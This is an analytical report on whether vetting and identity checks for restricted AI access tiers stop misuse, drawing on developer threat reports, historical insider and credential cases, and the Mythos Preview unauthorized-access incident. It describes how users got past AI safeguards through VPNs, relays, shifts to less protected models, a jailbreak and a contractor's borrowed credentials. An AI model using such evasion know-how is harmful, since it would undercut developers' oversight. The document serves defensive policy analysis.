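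OpenAI has found front organisations behind Russian influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that Russian operators apparently controlled the Social Research Center, a front in Latin America, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. OpenAI's evidence indicates that the center's local employees did not know they were working for a Russian group.

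Both fronts existed to mislead readers, and OpenAI does not appear to have found that either helped anyone get access to its models. The Latin American operators used ChatGPT from Russia through VPNs, which hide a user's location. But the Social Research Center, unlike the undercover testers' companies, had real staff who believed it was genuine. If a similar front applied for a vetted tier, its employees could pass identity verification and answer a reviewer's questions honestly, without knowing who controlled the organisation.

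### State-linked users

State-linked users had to get around regional blocks more often than any other barrier. Anthropic reports that three Iranian state propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open Claude accounts. The phone verifications would have cost them very little at black-market prices.

A biology case shows how quickly a determined operator can return. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

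Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities to develop the platform. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partner services that retained no data. The platform also sent more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Clymer and colleagues would use hired testers to measure how long it takes to regain access. A few days is very little for a research program that lasts years, although this operator had an advantage because it already dealt with resellers.

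The platform was one of several routes. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also serve harmful purposes. In another case, an account used to help write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Even a perfect check on the account's registered holder would not have identified the scientist.

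Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm. It concludes from the cases that trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities, since a filter cannot distinguish a therapeutic project from a harmful one when both involve the same work. This is a reasonable argument for knowing who the user is, but the scientists in these cases were real researchers, some with state support. Identity verification and proof of profession would tend to help them gain access. A program would have to exclude them because of their country or institute, or accept them and monitor what they do.

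Some state-linked users apparently signed up without hiding their identity or location. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used a single subscription to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic does not mention a false identity or evasion of a regional block. It closed his account too late to stop the system, which runs on a local model. A developer can withdraw access, unlike a seller of radioactive material, but this helps much less once the user has the finished product.

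The threat reports give the least complete information about the most capable hackers. Anthropic considers one operation (GTG-20006) consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, but does not explain how its operators obtained their accounts. Another espionage group probably worked from the Chinese city of Changsha and targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. Within a few years he could have the certificates and work history that Red Team Access requires of testers, which would leave his location and employer as the main reasons to refuse him.

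### Identity checks triggered by suspicion

Developers can also ask for identification after a user opens an account. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Its report does not give the number of accounts asked or failed. For Gemini, Google instead lists automated filters, protections built into the model and the disabling of malicious accounts.

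Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users the check, and it should work well against accounts in invented names. Alibaba, for example, would have had to produce thousands of faces at short notice. Such checks are much less useful against the other routes. The owner of a stolen key would pass, as would a gig worker who had registered the account himself, an employee of LKM or the Malian consultant. Honest customers who travel or use a VPN may also have to show a passport, and the checks miss malicious customers who attract no suspicion.

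A failure rate for identity checks would be hard to interpret even if Anthropic published one. It would presumably include honest people who would rather lose an account than hand over a passport, as well as resellers who abandon an account without trying to verify it. The number of accounts that passed and later turned out to be malicious would be more informative, because it would show how often misusers can produce a suitable person when asked to verify.

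Links between accounts are often better evidence than the identity attached to any one of them. Anthropic therefore tries to trace a suspicious network to an organisation and ban all of its accounts together. But when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one network can serve several organisations.

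Cooperation between developers can make it harder for repeat offenders to return. Anthropic found an operation that produced fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. If developers shared information about rejected applicants in the same way, a group that failed one developer's vetting would find it harder to pass another's.

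### Why restricted models hardly appear

Anthropic's report describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos models except for one distillation case. Restricting who can use the most capable models may not explain this, because only Mythos is closed to the general public. Anyone can open an account to use Fable, which has strong safeguards.

Fable's absence from the other cases is therefore evidence about safeguards that apply to every ordinary user. The exception is presumably Zhipu, which Anthropic says tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities. The safeguards degraded Zhipu's results, and its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model, which they considered less well protected. Filters on the stronger models also confined a researcher working on avian influenza from an unsupported region to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help.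 In both cases, the restrictions moved the user to a less protected model without a reviewer looking at anyone's documents.

Mythos is the better test of vetting. GTG-50020's efforts show that at least one criminal actor wanted a model that was not on sale, so lack of interest does not fully explain the clean record. But opportunity was limited, because only about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview in April, and the three-tier program began after the period the report covers. This clean record, from a few dozen organisations that secure critical software, is weak evidence about a program that accepts applications from small testing firms.

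Misusers may also have had vetted access to other models. The misuse cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic does not say whether any of the banned accounts had approval under the earlier Cyber Verification Program. A lack of misuse cases also does not rule out unauthorised access, as the April 2026 incident involving Mythos Preview shows.

Malicious users may also have entered vetted tiers and looked legitimate. Investigators caught many of the actors in these reports because the actors were evasive or careless. The Iranian propagandists hid their location but then named their institutions to Claude. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the operators tried to stay hidden. The Russian operators in Latin America mainly used the model to write reports to a superior. Anthropic banned two scientists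 who worked on venoms and toxins because they evaded its regional blocks. Its biological filter had let most of their work through.

An approved user would give investigators fewer such clues. He has no need to hide his location or rotate accounts, and Red Team Access permits exploit development. An investigator would have to notice that the target had not agreed to the attack, but the developer may be unable to see that. Even among the users Anthropic caught, much of the activity looked innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a drone swarm, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

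Suppose ten malicious users entered a vetted tier. If the developer had a 50% chance of detecting each one independently, it would miss all ten about once in 1,000 times. With a 5% chance, it would miss all ten about 60% of the time. A report of no misuse is therefore strong evidence of a clean tier only if detection is good, and no developer has published a detection rate for its vetted tier. The rate could be higher than for ordinary accounts, because there are fewer users to watch and Anthropic requires most of its vetted users to let it retain their data. It could also be lower, because vetted users are allowed to do things that would otherwise look suspicious.

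Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. This sample can help show how detected misusers behave, but it leaves out everyone the company missed.

Investigations that start with a victim partly offset this bias. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. In May, Google also reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker targeting a previously unknown flaw with an exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Evidence from an attack can reveal misuse that the developer's monitoring missed, but it often doesn't show which model the attacker used and is even less likely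 to show whether the account had passed an identity check.

Low-resource criminals are probably absent from vetted tiers because vetting excludes them. The hacktivist and the Bangladeshi producer used stolen keys and ordinary accounts, and neither seems to have had a company, client or certificate to cite in an application. This inference is much weaker for well-funded groups and state programs, which include registered businesses, working scientists and fronts with honest employees. Some could probably have supplied most of what a reviewer asks for. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many approved users they have removed for misuse and what first made them suspicious.

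## People and organisations that held genuine credentials

Threat reports cannot show how many well-resourced actors could satisfy a reviewer. Court cases and official investigations from other fields describe people and companies that held genuine credentials, or borrowed them from someone who did. Most of them never sought access to a restricted AI model, so we can only infer which checks they would have passed. The exception is a small group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in 2026.

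| Case | Class | Genuine credential | Time from first known step to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean IT workers (Arizona case) | State program | Real Americans' identities | About 3 years |
| "Jia Tan" | Unknown, possibly a state program | A long record of useful software work | 29 months |
| BlackCat attackers | Insider | Jobs in incident response | About 2 years |
| i-Soon | State program | A registered security company | About 8 years |
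| Integrity Technology Group | State program | A company listed on a stock exchange | About 3 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Well-funded group | Science degrees and registered companies | About 2 years |
| Bruce Ivins, if the FBI is right | Insider | A security clearance and a laboratory job | Nearly 7 years |
| Mythos Preview group | Casual misuser | A contractor's access | 2 weeks |

### Borrowed and rented identities

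North Korea's government raises money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies. Sanctions forbid most of these companies from hiring them, so the workers apply under other people's names. An American helper typically receives the employer's laptop, keeps it running at a US address and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The US Justice Department has published figures for several groups of helpers.

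| Justice Department case | Companies that hired the workers | American identities | Companies per identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman, Arizona (sentence in July 2025) | 311 | 68 | 4.6 |
| Massachusetts indictment (June 2025) | More than 100 | More than 80 | About 1.3 |
| Five guilty pleas (November 2025) | More than 136 | More than 18 | About 7.6 |

Agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Her operation had run for three years, and the companies employing the workers included a large television network and an aerospace manufacturer. Another helper, the Ukrainian Oleksandr Didenko, ran a business selling identities. Prosecutors said he managed as many as 871 of them, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison in February 2026.

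In two of the three cases, workers used each identity to get into several companies. An identity that passes one employer's checks will often pass the next employer's too, and employers that don't compare records can't detect the reuse.

The security training company KnowBe4 says it interviewed one of these workers four times by video in 2024, compared his face with the photo on his application and ran a background check before hiring him. The check came back clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real American, and the photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only when his laptop began loading malware, and it isolated the machine in under half an hour.

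A document check with a good face match might have caught him, since the real American's licence would have shown a different face. It would not have caught Minh Vong, a Maryland man whom the Justice Department prosecuted in its campaign against these schemes. Vong used his own name and an invented résumé to get jobs at 13 or more companies, and let a man in Shenyang, China, do the work. At one interview he held up his real driving licence and passport to the camera. The company hired him for a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration, which approved him for a government identity card.

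Someone like Vong could take the selfie for a Defense Access or Daybreak Blue account. A vetted tier is probably more exposed through approved organisations, whose employees can gain access without applying themselves. The AI developer then depends on the employer's hiring process, which these workers are practised at defeating. In the Massachusetts case, one of them reached export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Stricter vetting seems to have some effect, because the workers in Chapman's scheme also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and mostly failed.

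### "Jia Tan" and the xz backdoor

A person can build a genuine professional record under a false name. Most versions of Linux include xz, a free compression tool that one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. The software engineer Russ Cox, who compiled a timeline of the case, describes Jia Tan's work over the next two years as diligent and effective. During 2022 other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. By early 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of xz.

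The xz version released in February 2024 contained a backdoor. On affected systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through SSH, the usual program for remote server logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had included the new version in their stable releases.

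Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The case undermines confidence in public work as evidence of good intentions, because a reviewer who looked at Jia Tan's contributions in 2023 would have found a productive maintainer of important software. It does not show that identity verification fails, since Collin never asked for a passport. Requiring a document and a selfie would at least have forced the operation to find someone to appear in the photo.

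The operation also worked for 28 months before it released the backdoor, more than twice as long as a small firm must have been registered to seek Red Team Access. But the backdoor would have given access to a large share of the world's servers, which is unusually valuable. Access to an AI model may be worth much less, particularly if freely available models are only slightly behind, in which case fewer groups would wait that long for it.

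### Incident responders who used ransomware

Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin worked for DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. In 2023 the two men and an accomplice attacked American companies with BlackCat, a ransomware service whose operators took 20% of each payment. According to the indictment of October 2025, their five targets included a medical device maker, a pharmaceutical company and a doctor's office. One victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty that December. Prosecutors did not accuse either employer of wrongdoing.

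Goldberg could have truthfully completed an individual's application for Defense Access, which covers incident response. A search for convictions would presumably not have stopped him either. According to an FBI affidavit, he told agents in June 2025 that he had joined the scheme to get out of debt. A credit check might have revealed the debt, but many honest people owe money too.

Both men had careers to lose, so D in the decision rule was large and should have deterred them. They presumably thought they were unlikely to be traced, since they worked through a criminal service and took payment in cryptocurrency. The case is good evidence that qualified professionals sometimes become criminals, but weaker evidence that they would commit crimes through an AI account in their own names, where the developer may keep a record of every prompt.

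### Registered contractors of the Chinese state

i-Soon, a Chinese security company founded in 2010, sold hacking to its country's police and intelligence agencies. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against eight of its employees and two police officers. Prosecutors say that from about 2016 to 2023 i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of the two main security ministries and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It had more than 100 employees at times, and it also trained police officers. Outsiders learned the details in February 2024, when someone posted hundreds of its internal documents online.

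Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, runs training platforms for security professionals. In September 2024 the FBI took down a network of more than 200,000 hijacked cameras, routers and other devices that it said the company controlled. US agencies linked the network to a hacking group called Flax Typhoon. The company has rejected the accusations.

Both companies could have met many of Anthropic's requirements for a testing firm, including a registration several years old, public information about services and staff with real offensive skills, but their location in China would have ruled them out. To apply, either company would have needed a front organisation abroad, and the tests of company sellers show it could have bought one cheaply. i-Soon worked mainly for security agencies, so a question about customers could also have excluded it, if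 Anthropic still refuses applicants on that ground.

A sanctions check would not have flagged Integrity Technology Group until January 2025, when the US Treasury sanctioned the company. US agencies date the network of hijacked devices to mid-2021, about three and a half years earlier. Government reviewers may have known about the company well before the sanctions.

### Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and companies

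Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect whose members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. It had been a registered religious corporation since 1989. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had studied virology as a graduate student at Kyoto University. The sect bought chemicals and equipment through companies it owned.

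Suppliers who asked the sect for a company registration or a chemist's degree would have received genuine ones. The authorities had physical evidence of a weapon, which no check of customers' papers could have produced, but they delayed acting on it. Sarin killed people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and later that year police found traces of its breakdown products near one of the sect's compounds. They were preparing to raid the compound when the sect attacked the subway.

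The case also bears on the harm weights. A study for the Center for a New American Security by Richard Danzig and colleagues (2011) examined why Aum had much more success with chemistry than with biology. Its attempts with botulinum toxin failed, and the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 harmed nobody because it was a strain used in animal vaccines. Aum had money, laboratories and trained staff, but lacked some of the practical knowledge that biological weapons need. If an AI model could supply that knowledge, it would give this kind of applicant a large uplift.

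The biosafety certificate in Wybitul's proposal might have stopped Endo, depending on who issued it. If employers could certify their own staff, Aum could have had an employer it owned certify him. A regulator's inspection of the laboratory would have been harder to pass, although Aum's religious status made the authorities reluctant to intrude.

### Bruce Ivins and the 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland since 1980. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

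The scientific case relied heavily on a flask of spores that Ivins had prepared and looked after. The FBI found genetic variants in the letters that matched those in the flask. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences agreed that the evidence was consistent with this origin but found that science alone could not establish it. GAO criticised the FBI's statistical methods in 2014. Colleagues of Ivins also had access to the flask. The FBI says it ruled them out, but it had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government then paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

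If the FBI was right, Ivins is the clearest example of an insider whom nearly any check would approve. He had a genuine identity, a doctorate, published research and a security clearance. After his death, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. It found that his long history of mental illness should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have learned of it before 2001 if it had asked. This suggests that a better background check could have excluded him. Anthropic has even less information than the Army had, because it relies on organisations' own attestations.

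Even if the FBI was wrong, the case shows that knowing who had access may not be enough to identify the culprit. Investigators knew roughly which laboratories held the strain and could list the people who worked there, yet they took nearly seven years to reach a conclusion that is still disputed. An AI developer would have a similar problem if staff at an approved organisation shared a credential, because it could trace misuse to the organisation but not to a person.

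### The Mythos Preview incident

The only well-documented case of people using borrowed access to enter a restricted AI release involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced alongside Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the project had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other member organisations.

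Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documentation and an unnamed source, who provided screenshots and demonstrated the model live, according to a passage of the report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). This is good evidence that somebody in the group had access, but the account of what the group did with the model comes from the source alone.

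SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's explanation of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had credentials for that work. To find the model, the group used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, and guessed the web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones.

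At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. A later risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, gave a fuller account.

| Question | Bloomberg's report in April | Anthropic's statement in April | Anthropic's later risk report |
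|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in? | Members of a private Discord group | Under investigation | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How? | A contractor's credentials and a guessed address | Reportedly through a vendor's environment | A flaw that gave them an API key |
| For how long? | Since 7 April | No dates | Several weeks |
| Which models? | Mythos Preview and other unreleased models | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview and others outside their assigned work |

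The two accounts probably describe the same incident. Both involve vendors' staff, Mythos Preview and several weeks of access, and Anthropic received an outside tip in April, the month Bloomberg published. They differ on the method and who took part. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the contractor sharing the model with colleagues, which is closer to Anthropic's version. Some of the forum's members may also have been contractors.

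It is also unclear when the group lost access. O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*, writes that the group reportedly had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut it off. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Either way, Anthropic learned of the breach from an outsider, and the group might have kept its access for much longer if nobody had talked.

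Nobody in the group had to pass a check for Project Glasswing. The contractor had presumably satisfied an employer, and the others used the contractor's access. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its first risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to rate and label the models' answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, and it has raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. Some contractors therefore had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers, without the application that customers must make for a vetted tier.

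The members appear to have been enthusiasts who collect information about unreleased models. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building the simple test websites that The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions. They therefore resembled casual misusers. A passport check would probably have deterred most of them, but they avoided it by getting in through a friend who had a login. SiliconANGLE reports that they avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not detect them. If so, fear of being traced limited what they did with the model but did not stop them from using it.

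David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Modest assumptions support his view. If 3,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of sharing it improperly, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. If each person's chance is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is still about 26%.

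Lindner also believed that China must already have got in, and Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that foreign intelligence agencies had not. Neither had direct evidence that a state had got in, but one could have used the same route as this group. The group happened to include a contractor, whereas an intelligence service can recruit one deliberately, which gives the argument some support.

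A more specific claim appeared in June, when Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the export controls. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes the suspicion differently, as a belief that the group had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found in Fable 5. Fable 5 was on sale to the public, so this would be a failure of safeguards and would not be evidence about vetting. The claim is too uncertain to count as a second case.

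The government responded with an identity rule that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. A citizenship rule has the same weakness as other checks on individuals, because the North Korean workers in Chapman's scheme had American names and Vong had an American passport.

### Why the cases do not give a pass rate

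Calculating a pass rate requires the number of malicious applicants who tried as well as the number who succeeded. The Justice Department counted 311 companies that hired workers through Chapman's scheme but not the companies that rejected them. The pass rate per company would be 31% if the workers had applied to 1,000 companies and about 1% if they had applied to 30,000. Both totals are plausible for people who apply for jobs full-time over three years.

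The other cases are even less suitable. Ivins was one of many scientists with access to dangerous pathogens, and Goldberg was one of many incident responders. Their cases show that a harmful person can hold the credential, but investigators and journalists wrote about them because they were unusual. Counting only famous cases would make genuine credentials look far more dangerous than they are, although any count limited to cases that came to light also understates the danger by leaving out people who were never caught.

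The Mythos incident cannot be used to estimate Project Glasswing's failure rate, because the contractors worked for vendors and gained access by another route. Even if none of the roughly 50 member organisations misused the model, and Anthropic would certainly have noticed if one had, the true rate of misuse among similar organisations could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The rate for small testing firms could be higher.

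Most of the schemes in this section ran for two years or more before anyone exposed them, and the Mythos group was exposed after two weeks only because someone spoke to a journalist. The vetted tiers have existed for much less than two years. If a group entered one this year and took as long to expose as i-Soon did, the public would learn of it in 2034.

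## The risk left among approved users, and what reduces it

OpenAI acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that vetting will not prevent all misuse. The residual risk is the harm to expect from malicious actors who have access after the check.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) why some threat actors will get through: applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, legitimate organisations contain insiders, and manual vetting is hard to scale. The Forum drew on discussions among its member firms, so the developers themselves acknowledge these limits.

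Biosecurity bodies also treat vetting as one layer among several. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello value vetting partly because it lets a host monitor users after approving them, which nobody can do with a tool that anyone may download. In August, RAND, an American research institute, recommended nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The measures are aimed at actors ranging from lone individuals to state-backed groups, and lead author Steph Guerra also wants tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* shortlists seven strategies, none of which checks who the user is. They include filters on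 biological design tools and better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

These are expert judgements. They are useful for listing the ways a check can fail, but they do not show how often it does.

### Many novices or a few experts

People who agree on these points still disagree about how much risk vetting removes. One side argues that it removes most of the risk because it stops most novices. Novices are the majority of would-be misusers, and they gain the most from a model because it supplies the skill they lack. Wybitul's claim that access controls can deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries fits this view.

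Developers' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, mostly share this focus. The Frontier Model Forum found that their cyber thresholds centre on models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that can run an entire attack by themselves. Amazon's threshold, for example, concerns an attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work.

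The other side argues that the few who pass are the people best able to turn a model's help into serious damage. The Forum partly concedes this, noting that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though such attackers may be capable of the greatest harm. It suggests they might be less of a worry because they may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The second reason offers little reassurance about espionage, which states practise routinely.

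Some policies do mention more capable attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collects how developers describe threat actors in their policies on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while some developers discuss the risks without describing the attackers. A team with its own experts could pass many of the checks on skill and employment.

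The two sides can agree on every pass rate and still reach opposite conclusions because they assign different harm weights. In the worked example, which gives organised crime groups a weight of 20, the check removes more than half of the harm unless an approved state program does more than about 300 times as much harm as an approved casual misuser. Evidence on uplift should therefore be used to judge whether the ratio is likely to be above or below 300, and the answer may differ between cyber and biology.

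### Uplift in cyber attacks

The most detailed evidence for cyber comes from real attacks. In its September threat report, Anthropic judges uplift by how much faster, wider and deeper AI made an attack.

It found large gains at the bottom of the scale, as with the lone hacktivist who worked with stolen keys. In about 34 hours, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

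The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 was already skilled, and it still gained from AI. Its agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow spies down by learning to recognise their tools, which the spies then had to replace by hand. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, and the group stole over 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa.

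The number of targets in hand-picked cases is a poor measure of harm, but nothing in these cases suggests that a state program gets hundreds of times as much out of a model as a determined individual does. They are consistent with Anthropic's claim that the gap between determined attackers has narrowed. None involves a casual misuser, who would probably give up before doing much damage with any model.

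This evidence favours the first side if vetting reliably stops low-resource criminals, who seem to have gained most and were left out of the worked example. Suppose that 100 of them also apply, each with a weight of 20 and a 5% chance of passing. The check then removes 78% of the harm instead of 63%. If half of them pass, it removes only 57%. The case for vetting in cyber therefore depends heavily on how well it stops these criminals, and much less on how well it stops students.

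Rare catastrophes could reverse this. The Forum lists NotPetya among the precedents that developers should study. Russian military intelligence released the malware in 2017, and it cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion, more than a very large number of ordinary break-ins combined. But Russia did it without a modern AI model, and uplift is only the harm a model adds. Giving state actors a high weight in cyber risk would require evidence that AI makes such attacks more likely or more destructive, and a few espionage cases do not provide it.

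### Uplift in biology

Controlled experiments in biology seem at first to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a series of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the task sets without models, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

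*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, the largest and longest of its kind. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps of building a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. A later analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no gain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

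The results are consistent if models are much better at supplying knowledge than hands-on skill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes the related point that a user still has to get materials, find equipment and work within the limits of a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more alarmed, and argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial is evidence against this for untrained people, but it used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

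The study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't measure how much AI models help people who already have laboratory skills and a laboratory, because the experts in it worked without models. Zhang and colleagues do cite an earlier test in which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at practical troubleshooting, even in the experts' own specialities. They also found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were missing some of the available help, and a trained biologist might miss less.

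The weights also behave differently in biology, because a contagious pathogen would do roughly the same damage whoever released it. The ratio between two classes' weights therefore depends mainly on how much the model raises each one's chance of success and how willing each is to go through with it. If the model raises that chance by 1 in 100,000 for a casual misuser and by 1 in 100 for a group with a laboratory, the ratio is 1,000 before accounting for willingness. These numbers are illustrative, but a gap of that kind is plausible when novices get stuck on the laboratory work.

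The evidence therefore supports the second side better in biology than in cyber. A violent sect like Aum Shinrikyo may be a greater concern than a state program, because it has its own scientists and would be willing to use the weapon, while a government has its own population to protect from an epidemic. Such groups are so rare that a developer learns very little from an average over applicants, and needs to know whether its check would stop one of these groups.

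### Controls that apply after approval

Developers have more chances to act after they approve a user. Anthropic and OpenAI use seven kinds of control, several of which they tightened during 2026.

Anthropic retains most participants' data, and its staff review automated flags by default. On the Claude Console, its platform for developers, every administrator counts towards Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users, and if a customer exceeds its cap, all its teams lose the extra access until it is back under. OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Under OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, organisations may instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering login details on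 a fake page. Anthropic will require the same of Defense Access from 15 December, when it will also stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier. It already requires Console customers in the two upper tiers to switch off API keys.

Contracts add the threat of financial liability. Under OpenAI's terms, an approved organisation is responsible for everything that anyone does with its credentials. It may not share or sell access, and it must report suspected misuse immediately. If a third party claims money from OpenAI because the organisation broke the terms, the organisation must pay, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt from this duty where the law forbids them to accept it.

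The ratings below are judgements from how each control works, since neither developer has published measurements.

| Control | Casual misuser or low-resource criminal | Organised crime group | Well-funded group | State program | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained logs and monitoring | Strong: crude requests stand out, and a real name deters | Some: catches carelessness, but the name may be rented | Some: real clients make attacks look routine | Little: can do revealing steps on other systems | Strong: the record leads to him |
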